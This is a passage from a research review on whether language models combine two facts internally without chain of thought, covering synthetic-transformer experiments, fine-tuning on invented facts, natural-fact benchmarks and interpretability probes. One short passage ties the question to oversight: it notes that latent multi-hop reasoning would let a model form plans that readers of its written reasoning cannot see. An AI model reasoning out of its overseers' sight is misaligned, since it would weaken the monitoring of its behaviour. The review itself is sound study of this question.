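If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, training those layers on the facts should fix the failure. The researchers collected layer-5 activations for entities and relations, combined them into pairs that represented the isolated facts, and fed the pairs into layer 6. They then trained layers 6 to 8 to output the right entity. For example, the activations for e302 and r9 had to produce the entity that r9 leads to from e302. The training included no two-hop question that contained an isolated fact.

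Accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially after 7,750 steps of this training, compared with 3.5 million steps for the original model. The training changed the model itself rather than a single run, so the result shows what is enough to repair the network but is only indirect evidence of what was wrong with it. This test still supports the explanation better than any other in the paper, because the researchers added little beyond what they believed was missing. However, they alternated this training with rounds of ordinary training, which could also have altered the lower layers.

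They describe the original upper layers as having learned to map representations to outputs rather than to reason over them. This is too broad, since the same layers successfully look up second-hop facts in Test-II and Test-OI. All the results fit the narrower description that the upper layers have no usable copy of the isolated facts. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this explanation "depth-local storage" in *DiscoLoop* and attribute it to earlier work.

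The retraining experiment can't show which of the two descriptions is right, because it covered all 2,000 isolated facts. If the researchers had retrained the model on half of those facts and tested it on the other half, success would have suggested that the model had lacked a general skill, while failure would have suggested that it had lacked the individual facts.

### Running the same layers twice

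Zili Zhang and colleagues also built a looped transformer, which, like Ouro, passes the text through the same layers more than once. They gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4 and trained the model from scratch. The layers that perform the second hop therefore also store any fact that the first pass can look up. In the paper's main comparison, the looped model reached 97 per cent on Test-IO and 84 per cent on Test-OO. An appendix gives only 60 per cent for Test-OO, possibly because the models differed in depth. Deeper looped models did better on these questions, and one with four layers reached only about 10 per cent on Test-OO.

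The researchers also compared the bridge entity's activation in layer 5 with its activation in layer 1 when it appears as an ordinary input. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

Sharing weights changes both where the facts are stored and how the model represents entities, so the repair alone doesn't show which change mattered. A further experiment partly separated these effects. The researchers kept the upper and lower weights distinct and gave the upper four layers extra training on all facts, entered as ordinary token embeddings. Test-IO rose to nearly 100 per cent, so supplying the facts to the upper layers was enough to repair the second hop when the first fact was exposed. But the extra training also damaged the model's ability to start from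 an isolated fact. Test-OI fell from over 80 per cent to about 6, and Test-OO reached only about 4.

Fu and colleagues found a looped model that failed on some two-hop questions in a way that fact storage could not easily explain. They built two separate sets of 500 entities, each with 5,000 facts. The model learned all 10,000 facts, but its 10,000 two-hop training questions came only from the first set. After training, it answered 71.1 per cent of new two-hop questions about the first set and 8.3 per cent about the second. Yet in both sets, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after the first pass. The same layers could also recall each individual fact in one pass.

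The problem was the form of the activation. Its cosine similarity to the bridge entity's token embedding, the vector with which the model represents that entity in its input, was only about 0.3. Between the two passes, Fu and colleagues therefore mixed the embedding into the activation:

h ← (1 − α) · h + α · Norm(W[b])

Here b is the entity the model itself gives the highest probability, W[b] is its embedding, Norm rescales that embedding, and α sets the proportions. Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent with α at 0.1, and approached 100 per cent with α at about 0.5.

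This is more direct evidence of an unusable bridge entity than anything in the 8-layer experiment. The researchers intervened on the failing questions themselves, without changing the weights or supplying the correct entity. In the 8-layer model, the bridge entity was usable with other relations, and the second fact seems to be missing from the upper layers.

### When looping does not help

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used the same two-set design and got much worse results. Neither their plain looped model nor an ordinary 8-layer transformer ever correctly answered more than 1.2 per cent of two-hop questions about the second set.

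The amount of two-hop training may explain part of the difference from Zili Zhang and colleagues' looped model. That model was trained on 7.2 two-hop questions per exposed fact, while Zhang and Chen's models were trained on two, or four in an additional experiment. Zhang and Chen cite two other studies in which looped models succeeded with about 6.8 and 12.6 questions per fact. The tests also differ in difficulty, because no entity from the second set serves as a bridge in training in the two-set design, whereas nearly every entity does in the 8-layer experiment.

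Fu and colleagues had also proposed a looped architecture, DiscoLoop, which adds a decoded embedding to the activation at every position between passes. They report nearly perfect accuracy on both sets of entities. Zhang and Chen trained it 32 times in various configurations, and it never learned to answer questions about the second set. In their runs, the first pass memorised the answers to the training questions and the second pass copied them. When they blocked this copying, two runs reached 97 and 100 per cent. Zhang and Chen don't know how the original runs avoided the problem, because Fu and colleagues did not specify the model size or training settings for this task.

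Zhang and Chen were mainly interested in another difference between such experiments and real language models. Controlled studies often train a model to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen designed a family of looped models, called Baton, that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as a token embedding. One version ended with an average accuracy of 99 per cent on the second set when trained to predict only the answers. When the same version was trained to predict every token, its accuracy peaked at 78 per cent on average and then fell to 49 per cent.

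During this decline, the model still recalled every fact. At the end of training, it also identified the right bridge entity for at least 86 per cent of the questions in 17 of 18 runs, some of which had modified training targets. Writing the correct bridge entity into the model raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. Most of the loss therefore arises in the second hop, even though the bridge entity is present as an embedding and both passes use the same weights. Zhang and Chen could not explain the decline.

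The logit lens would give much the same result in all these models, with a readable bridge entity followed by a wrong answer. One model fails because the second fact is missing from the layers that need it, another because the bridge entity has the wrong form, and Baton for an unknown reason.

### What other training studies add

In Yao, Du and colleagues' *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), small GPT-2 models answered nearly all the two-hop questions they had not seen in training. This doesn't conflict with the failures above. The researchers withheld questions at random, so the facts in a test question would normally also appear in training questions, as in Test-II.

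Yao and colleagues found that questions with more hops required far more training data. With 500 entities and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for 99.9 per cent accuracy on two-hop questions. The model needed about 200,000 questions to exceed 80 per cent on three hops, and 2 million on four. The main reason was the number of possible combinations of relations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were again enough.

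*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tested the effect of exposure in ordinary English, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had attributes such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. The researchers divided the people into two groups and added two-hop statements to the pretraining text for only one group. For the other group, a model answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born.

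The researchers tried nine ways of adding statements about the exposed group. The best raised two-hop accuracy for that group to 76 per cent in a GPT-2 model and 78 per cent in a Llama-style model. Accuracy for the unexposed group never exceeded 2 per cent. Adding only statements that named the bridge entity did not help even the exposed group. In a separate comparison without added statements, GPT-2 models with 354 million and 774 million parameters did no better on the unexposed group than the one with 124 million.

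These results show that the effect of exposure extends beyond meaningless symbols, but they don't confirm the explanation from the 8-layer model. Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group, so both facts in an unexposed person's question were isolated, as in Test-OO. The study has no counterpart to Test-OI or Test-IO, so it can't show whether the second hop causes the failures. It also measured only answers. The 76 per cent may not reflect a general ability to combine facts, since the researchers suspect that the added statements created associations with particular people.

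### From small models to pretrained ones

Even a complete account of the 8-layer model would show that a transformer can fail in this way, not that larger pretrained models do. In the experiment, every entity is one token, every question has the same form, and a fact is either exposed or isolated. A pretrained model meets real facts in many wordings, often alongside related facts. The experiment's training data also had an unusually high ratio of two-hop questions to facts, 7.2, compared with the ratio of about 0.5 that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites for a widely used dataset based on Wikipedia.

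To test real facts, Zili Zhang and colleagues extracted a densely connected part of Wikidata and kept the ratio at 7.2. A looped model with the GPT-2 design reached 79 per cent on Test-IO and 66 per cent on Test-OO. This shows that the repair can work with real facts in natural language. But the researchers trained these models for this experiment, so the result is not evidence about how an existing language model fails.

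Small models sometimes predict the behaviour of larger ones. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Synthetic experiments on models with fewer than 100 million parameters had correctly predicted several differences between architectures, including the benefit of adding direct connections between neighbouring tokens. These predictions were about which design would perform better, not about the internal cause of a particular error.

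In Allen-Zhu's own two-hop test, the prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Almost every model scored close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50 per cent. The prompts contained all the necessary facts, so the failures can't be due to facts stored in the wrong layers. In a synthetic multi-hop task, a small transformer quickly became almost perfect when its training included examples of the skill. A transformer can therefore learn the skill from suitable examples, but the larger models had mostly not learned it from web text.

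If the explanation from the 8-layer model also holds for pretrained models, their failures should depend mainly on whether the second fact appeared in combination with others during training, and much less on the first fact. Testing this requires control over what the model was trained on, which researchers can partly achieve by fine-tuning a large model on invented facts.

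## Invented facts and real facts give opposite impressions of the same ability

Fine-tuning lets researchers control how a capable pretrained model learns a few hundred facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans used it to teach four language models pairs of invented facts. All four failed to combine the facts without chain of thought, and the researchers concluded that language models lack a general ability to do so. They dropped that conclusion in a 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, because models could combine an invented fact with a real one they knew from pretraining.

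### What invented facts rule out

A model that correctly names the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have been trained on a sentence that mentions both the song and Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues call it a spurious success when a model gets the answer from memory or through a shortcut, without combining the facts of who performed the song and whom he married. Experimenters can rarely rule this out with real facts, because the companies behind the largest models do not publish their training data.

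The experimenter writes every text that mentions an invented fact. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of three names. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. If no training text mentions Russ and Showing together, a model that reliably gives Showing as the birth city of Russ's spouse must have drawn on both facts.

The researchers turned each chain into four question-answer pairs: one for each single fact, one two-hop question with an immediate answer, and the same two-hop question with the reasoning written out. They used templates to phrase each pair in 30 ways. For 450 "demonstrated" chains, the training data contained all four pairs, so that the models could learn how to answer two-hop questions. For the other 243 chains, it contained only the single facts, and the two-hop questions about these chains served as the test. The training set therefore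 had

450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580

question-answer pairs, and the models saw each of them once.

The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Every test prompt included 20 solved examples. When Llama and Qwen had to answer immediately, the researchers restricted their output to names that were valid answers to some test question, so neither could fail by giving an answer in the wrong form.

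All four models learned the single facts. When they could write out their reasoning, they also answered the new two-hop questions well, so they could use the facts as well as repeat them. GPT-4o did worse on these questions than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without written reasoning, all four models scored at chance on the two-hop questions.

Accuracy alone could hide a partial ability, because a model might favour the right city slightly without ranking it first. The researchers therefore also measured the loss:

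loss = −ln p(right answer)

A model that spreads its probability evenly over 243 cities has a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. If it gave the right city a probability of 5 per cent, the loss would fall to 3.0, even if the model still answered wrongly because another city had 10 per cent. Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. In Llama and Qwen, the two stayed almost identical throughout training, so the models did not favour the right city even slightly.

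The result was the same when Llama's training data left out the chain-of-thought examples or all the two-hop examples. Both facts in every test question were isolated, meaning neither had been part of a two-hop question in training. The small transformer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* nearly always failed on such pairs too. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that each demonstrated bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop fact, which may have made memorising the answers easier than learning to combine facts.

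### Two repairs that did not work

If the facts were distributed over the layers at random, storing them in the wrong order could not be the only cause of a complete failure. A model that stored Hay's birthplace in earlier layers than the marriage would identify Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But about half the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50 per cent.

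The researchers tested this by forcing the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts, then all layers on two-hop questions, and ran this sequence twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. This makes the order of the facts a less likely explanation, although training all the layers in the last stage could have partly undone that order.

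In a second attempt, they added a training term that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of the phrase that describes it. One version rewarded activations that the logit lens decoded as "Hay", and the other rewarded activations that resembled the vector for "Hay" as an input word. Neither version improved the two-hop answers.

This second result shows less than it seems to. The model learned to produce the bridge entity for the training questions, but both measures stayed near chance on the test questions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have answered the test questions correctly if training had made it produce the bridge entity for them too.

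### Facts that share a document or a prompt

Llama 3 8B did better when the researchers put both facts of a chain in the same training document, with the marriage first and the birthplace second. It then answered two-hop questions above chance without chain of thought. *The Two-Hop Curse* counts this as latent reasoning, but it also suggests a simpler explanation. Since "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same document, the model can learn to predict one from the other without using Hay.

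This condition may therefore show how spurious successes arise in pretraining. Someone who tested the finished model without seeing its training documents could easily conclude that it had combined two facts.

Separating the facts with a few sentences about the couple's height and climbing trips made little difference to the effect. When the researchers inserted facts about three other chains, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other chains, accuracy dropped to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

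In another condition, the researchers put both facts in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, and mixed them in random order with the facts from ten other chains. Llama again scored above chance. This is better evidence that it can combine facts, because it could not have learned a link between Russ and Showing beforehand. But it did not have to recall either fact, since its attention heads could find both in the prompt.

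Llama's success does not show that models of its size can generally answer two-hop questions from facts in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's models mostly guessed on such questions, and they did no better with other wordings, answer formats or subjects.

### One invented and one natural fact

For the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts that each link a fictional person to a real entity. The second hop was a real fact about that entity. For example, a model might learn that an invented woman's favourite composer is Mozart, then be asked when her favourite composer was born. The benchmark has 18 sets of 20 such invented facts.

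Models answered only around 20 per cent of these questions correctly on average without chain of thought, and accuracy varied considerably with the type of entity. But the two facts cannot have appeared together in pretraining, because the fictional person had not been invented yet, and the fine-tuning texts supplied only the first fact. A model that does better than it would by guessing common answers must therefore have combined facts it learned separately.

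| How the model got the two facts | Two-hop answers without chain of thought | Shortcut that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | at chance | none needed |
| Both invented, in the same training document | above chance | a learned link from the first name to the answer |
| Both invented, in the prompt | above chance | no learned link, but no recall needed either |
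| First invented, second natural | about 20% on average | guessing a common answer |

The subtitle of the 2024 version states that models "trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C". This is wrong as a general claim, because the models in the later experiment had learned both links and could sometimes follow them to C. The revised paper limits the claim to combining two invented facts. The original measurements are still valid, but they no longer support a conclusion about two-hop reasoning in general.

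Balesni and colleagues call the opposite error a spurious failure, in which a model fails because the artificial experiment is unlike the way it normally acquires knowledge. The question interested them partly because it affects oversight. A model that could not combine even two facts internally would have to write out any complicated plan, and people could read it. The first version of their paper suggested that this limitation might make harmful behaviour easier to detect, but the revised version warns against relying on this.

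The researchers have no good explanation for why a natural fact makes such a difference. Results from the small transformer suggest one. It usually succeeded when the first fact was isolated and the second had appeared in other combinations during training. Facts about a well-known composer have probably appeared in many combinations in pretraining, whereas the fact about the invented woman has not. If this is the reason, models should do worse when the first fact is natural and the second invented, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

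### Evidence from inside fine-tuned models

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* examines why models have trouble using facts learned by fine-tuning. Three models were fine-tuned on false facts about real people, such as a new citizenship, and then given two-hop questions, such as who is head of state of the person's country. Their answers were correct for 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts and 86 to 91 per cent of the second-hop facts (here, who leads the new country). But they answered only 30 per cent of 213 two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51 to 54 per cent when the same questions concerned the person's real country.

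When the models were wrong, they often gave the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state. To test whether the fault lay in how the model represented the bridge, the experimenter replaced the activation at the end of the phrase describing it with one taken from the original model as it read the new country's name in a neutral sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 21–28 per cent, depending on the training method, to about 55 per cent. Inserting an activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent, so the improvement depended on the content of the inserted activation.

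This is good evidence that these models could still carry out the second hop and that the fine-tuned fact had not given them a usable bridge entity. The experiment also included the two extra training terms that Balesni and colleagues had used. Qwen2.5 answered correctly 29 per cent of the time with one and 26 per cent with the other, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. A new training term, which made the activation match the original model's representation of the country, raised accuracy to 71 per cent.

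The same fault may not explain the complete failure on the 693 invented chains. In the newer experiment, the bridge was always a real entity that the model had already learned to represent and use. The model has no such representation of Hay, the invented spouse, from pretraining, and the fact about Hay's birthplace is also new to it.

### Natural facts with fewer shortcuts

Balesni and colleagues also tested real facts, using the questions that Biran and colleagues built from Wikidata. They applied the same shortcut filters and counted only questions for which the model knew each individual fact. In the first version of the paper, nine models did much worse without chain of thought than with it. Without it, they answered no questions correctly in more than half of the categories.

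Some of these zeros may be due to small samples rather than the general failure. Each model received 1,500 questions spread across many categories, and only some of the questions counted. If a category has five qualifying questions and a model's true success rate is 20 per cent, the model will get all five wrong about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The successes are also uncertain, because the models may have read the two facts in the same document.

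*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* addresses that second problem by excluding questions in which the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training. In a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the first entity is Johansson and the answer is the United States. The safeguard depends on how well the researchers could estimate what was in the models' training data.

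When the bridge entity was a country, the best models correctly answered about 80 per cent of the questions whose parts they knew, a composition gap of about 20 per cent. When it was a year, they correctly answered about 5 per cent, a gap of about 95 per cent. An experimenter who tested only one type of question could therefore have found a strong ability or almost none, depending on the type. An average over both would mainly reflect how many questions of each type the test contained.

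The shortcut filter does not explain why countries are easier. Models may have had more practice with countries, because text about capitals, currencies, languages and leaders often requires a reader to get from a person or place to a country and then to another fact. These results are from 2024, and newer models do much better on some questions with numerical bridges.

### Numbers as bridge entities

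Greenblatt's questions, published in January 2026, use a number to connect facts from unrelated fields. One question uses the atomic number of technetium, 43, to specify the 1943 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and asks who won it. The answer is George de Hevesy. Because the number is often the only connection, an experimenter can pair facts that few people would have reason to mention together.

This makes memorisation unlikely but does not rule it out for every question. De Hevesy won the prize for using isotopes as tracers, and technetium later became a common tracer in medicine, so some documents about nuclear medicine probably mention both. The number may therefore not be the only link between them. Such coincidences are much less likely to explain a high score over many questions than one correct answer.

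Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of Greenblatt's two-hop questions and 34 per cent of his three-hop questions. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* gives a three-hop example that asks for the motto of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union matches the atomic number of cadmium. The model has to get from cadmium to 48, from 48 to Arizona, and from Arizona to "Ditat Deus". Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored close to chance on three-hop questions.

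If Gemini retrieved every fact independently with the same probability, its score of 60 per cent on two-hop questions would imply a probability of about 0.77 per fact and a score of about 46 per cent on three-hop questions. Its actual three-hop score was lower, perhaps because a longer chain makes each step less reliable or because the added facts, such as state mottos, are harder to recall.

Gemini's two-hop score can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent for years, because the questions differ and Greenblatt's questions were not limited to facts the model knew. But Gemini scored far above GPT-4 on the same questions, so newer models have clearly improved on this type of question.

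### Later models in 2026

Researchers have since tested newer models without chain of thought on a much wider range of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. It relates a model's success to the time a person would need for the same task. These tasks require many skills, so the results do not isolate the ability to combine facts.

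Early results suggested that, without chain of thought, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people 30 minutes, compared with 2 to 3 minutes for earlier models. Subramani (2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*) suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training and wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of them.

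Four of the questions are useful to compare because they identify a city in different ways but then require the same steps. The model must identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and give the element with that atomic number.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
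| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy fell from 62 to 20 per cent when the question described Ulm as Einstein's birth city instead of naming it. Astra could presumably name Einstein's birth city if asked directly, so the extra step itself seems to make the question harder. The difference between 70 and 62 per cent is too small to mean much with 50 attempts each.

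The test is informal, as Subramani acknowledges. Repeating a question 20 or 50 times shows how reliably a model answers it, but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. Subramani also selected the published examples because they were instructive. Not every fact was tested separately, so we can't calculate a composition gap or tell how many of Sol's errors come from missing facts. Even so, Astra's answers make it hard to argue that current language models can combine facts only when they write out the steps. Astra apparently wrote none, since its output contained no reasoning and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 attempts.

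Subramani thinks Astra may do better because it is a looped transformer, which would give later passes another chance to retrieve facts from the early layers. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence. Outside researchers cannot tell from the scores whether either explanation is right, and they have no access to Astra's activations.

### What a correct answer establishes

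A model that does better than chance on questions with one invented and one natural fact can combine separately learned facts under those conditions. A single well-controlled success refutes the claim that language models cannot do this at all, but it does not establish how often the model combines facts in ordinary use, or whether it could combine two invented ones. A failure does not prove that models lack the ability, because it may depend on how the model learned the facts or how the experimenter asked for them.

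It also doesn't show how the model reaches the answer internally. In the invented woman example, the model might first identify Mozart and then retrieve his year of birth. But fine-tuning could also have made its representation of the woman so similar to its representation of Mozart that her name brings up his year of birth directly. The model would then have combined the facts during training and would not need to form a separate representation of Mozart when it answers.

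For the same reason, the number of hops in a question is only the number of steps a person would probably take to answer it, and a model may skip some of them. Subramani considers skipping steps unlikely for most of the questions that Astra answered but does not rule it out.

An intervention can provide the missing evidence for a particular model and type of question. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, the models that had learned to represent the new country in a usable form answered 51 to 53 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions correctly. When the experimenter put the old country back into the activation at the end of the phrase describing it, accuracy fell to between 12 and 31 per cent. Many of the correct answers therefore depended on which country the model represented at that point.

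## Correct answers reached by two different routes

A model that correctly answers a two-hop question may have first found the intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, or gone straight from the question to the final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (ICML 2026) looked for both routes on questions that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly. Whether they could read the bridge entity in the activations depended strongly on the type of question.

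### Following three values through the layers

Each of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks has the form y = g(f(x)). In one, x is a film such as *Cape Fear*, f(x) is its director, Martin Scorsese, and g(f(x)) is his birth year, 1942. In another, x is the word "bogus", f(x) is its antonym "authentic", and g(f(x)) is the Spanish translation "auténtico". The model takes the stepwise route, which they call compositional, if it computes f(x) on the way to the answer, and the direct route if it doesn't.

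They kept only examples in which the model got every step right. They also dropped six of the 18 tasks because the model combined the steps correctly in fewer than ten examples.

For each example, they applied the logit lens in every layer and at every token from the input to the start of the answer. Each reading ranks the whole vocabulary, and a value's score is its reciprocal rank:

reciprocal rank = 1 / (position in the ranking)

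A word's score is 1 divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. For each layer, the researchers took the best score at any token position and averaged it over the examples. This gives one curve each for the input, the intermediate answer and the final answer, and each curve peaks at the layer where that value is easiest to read. They summarised each example by the highest score its intermediate answer reached in any layer. Some tasks can also be solved with the steps in another order, such as translating "bogus" before finding its antonym, so they tracked the intermediate answer from that order too.

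### Antonyms and film directors

When the researchers pooled correct answers from all 12 tasks, the readability of the input peaked first, then that of the intermediate answer, then that of the final answer. This order suggests a stepwise route, but it misdescribes some of the tasks. In the Spanish task, the antonym was clearly readable before its translation, but in the film task, the birth year emerged without any readable sign of the director. Even two arithmetic tasks with the same structure, one adding 10 and doubling and the other adding 100 and doubling, left different traces.

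Individual examples also fell mostly into two groups. In 82 per cent of them, the intermediate answer's best score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all the Spanish examples had high scores and nearly all the film examples had low ones, while the scores for adding 100 and doubling were spread more evenly. In four other models, between 77 and 85 per cent of examples fell into these two groups.

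The measure creates part of this split. A score of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and a score between 0.1 and 0.5 means third to tenth. All lower places, in a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, score below 0.1. An intermediate answer in fifteenth place would be a fairly strong trace, but it falls into the same group as one in fifty-thousandth place. High scores are more informative, because an unrelated word would rarely reach first or second place.

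Accuracy did little to predict which route the model used. Across the 12 tasks, how often the model combined the steps correctly correlated only weakly with how readable the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). With so few tasks, two unrelated measures would correlate at least that strongly about one time in eight. In the other four models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

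### When the input already points towards the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the direct route is available when the model's vocabulary vectors already link inputs to answers in a regular way. To test this, they took the average embedding e(x) of the input's tokens and the unembedding vector u(y) of the answer's first token. Then they measured how well one simple rule per task predicts the second from the first. An earlier version of the paper used a matrix A:

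u(y) ≈ A · e(x)

The 2026 revision used a shift, which adds the same vector b to every input:

u(y) ≈ e(x) + b

The researchers fitted each rule on 100 examples and tested it on the rest, measuring the cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors. On tasks where the rule worked better, the intermediate answer tended to be less readable. The r² was 0.53 with the matrix and 0.65 with the shift, which gave values from 0.61 to 0.75 in the other four models. This relationship is much stronger than the one with accuracy and is unlikely to be a coincidence, even with only 12 tasks.

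Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model computes a relation in a single step if it learned to represent that relation well during pretraining, and combines several steps if it did not. They expect the stepwise route to work better on new combinations, but they did not test this.

The geometry may also simply reflect how similar the answers are. Most directors were born within a few decades, and the vectors for those decades are probably similar, so a rule that predicted roughly the same vector for every film could achieve a high cosine similarity without distinguishing one film from another. This would not work for Spanish antonyms, which are much more varied. Consistent with this explanation, the rule for the second step alone, from director to birth year, predicted the readability of the intermediate answer almost as well (r² = 0.51), while the rule for the first step did not predict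 it (r² = 0.02). Only the second step ends in the same answers as the full task. Comparing each rule with a constant prediction would show how much of the relationship comes from the answers being alike.

### What the logit lens could have missed

The model may have used the director as an intermediate step even if the logit lens doesn't detect him. The lens tracks only the first token of each value, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese. The model may represent Scorsese as a particular film-maker without becoming any more likely to produce the word "Martin".

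The answer has the same limitation. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is "194", and the curve for the birth year shows only the decade. The model might estimate the decade of birth from the film's age, going from title to release date to decade. That route is also stepwise, but its intermediate answer is different from the one the researchers looked for.

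As a check, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with the repeated-token version of Patchscopes. The tasks with a readable intermediate answer generally still had one, but the r² with the embedding geometry fell to 0.30. They think the logit lens may suit these intermediate answers better, since this version of Patchscopes was designed to recover the model's next word. Both tools express an activation as single tokens, so they could miss the same things, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

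*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of information that a model uses but a vocabulary-based tool does not show. The researchers developed the Jacobian lens, which calculates the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of changing an activation on the words a model produces then or later. Unlike the logit lens, it does not assume that every layer uses the same format. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage broken into lines of a certain width and asked it to continue. The model broke its own lines at about the right length, although no numbers appeared in the lens readings. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line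 breaks.

If the researchers had tested only the line breaks, they might have concluded that the model does not track length. Similarly, Llama 3 might use information about a film's director in a form that neither the logit lens nor Patchscopes translates into his name.

A readable value may also play no part in the answer. In another Anthropic experiment, the word "Spanish" was readable while Claude processed a Spanish passage, whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed Claude's answer when it was asked to name the language. When Claude was asked about a famous author in that language, the replacement changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish.

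The prompt could also influence the route. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left out any description of the steps to avoid pushing the model towards the stepwise route. A question about "the director of *Cape Fear*" names the first step, so a model that answers directly in their format might proceed stepwise when given such a question.

### Swapping the intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested whether the readable values affect the output. They patched activations between tasks that share a first step. For instance, in one run the model finds the antonym of "philosophical" ("practical") and translates it into German ("praktisch"). The experimenter saves the activation in which "practical" is most readable and inserts it into a Spanish run that should turn "bogus" into "auténtico". If the model uses the inserted antonym, it should now favour "práctico", a word that neither run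 would normally produce.

On average, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the scores of the new Spanish answer and the German answer rose by 0.20 and 0.24. The rise in the new Spanish answer's score is good evidence that the inserted activation carried a usable antonym. But the activation evidently also carried the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The large fall in the original answer's score shows mainly that the patch disrupted the run.

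The effects were smaller for two tasks about products and companies, and within those tasks they were weaker in examples without a readable intermediate answer. This is only weak evidence for a direct route, because the researchers inserted the activation around layer 18, where intermediate answers were most readable in other examples. A patch there could easily miss an intermediate answer represented elsewhere or in another form.

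None of the other 17 tasks starts by finding a film's director, so the film task has no partner for the patch. The patch also requires a source in which the intermediate answer is readable, and the film task hardly provides one. The evidence for the clearest example of a direct route is therefore the lack of a readable intermediate answer, with no intervention to confirm it.

The causal evidence for the stepwise route is stronger in larger models. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and replaced the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate answer took effect in earlier layers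 than swapping the final answer, so the inserted direction probably did not just encode the final answer.

The remaining 30 to 46 per cent of trials do not measure how often Claude uses a direct route. Swaps in these experiments failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens, which could mean that the model did not use the concept or represented it in another form.

### Sorting answers before looking inside

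The same problem arises with a single fact. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned where she was born, or it may only associate her name with Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) introduced datasets called PRISM to separate such cases. It studied GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and the Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, released in 2023. These models are now old, but the method does not depend on them.

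Saynova and colleagues sorted the completions by three tests:

1. Is the completion a fact of the right type, such as a place name after "was born in"?
2. Is it stable? They called a completion confident if it was among the model's three likeliest in at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and a guess if it appeared there in only one.
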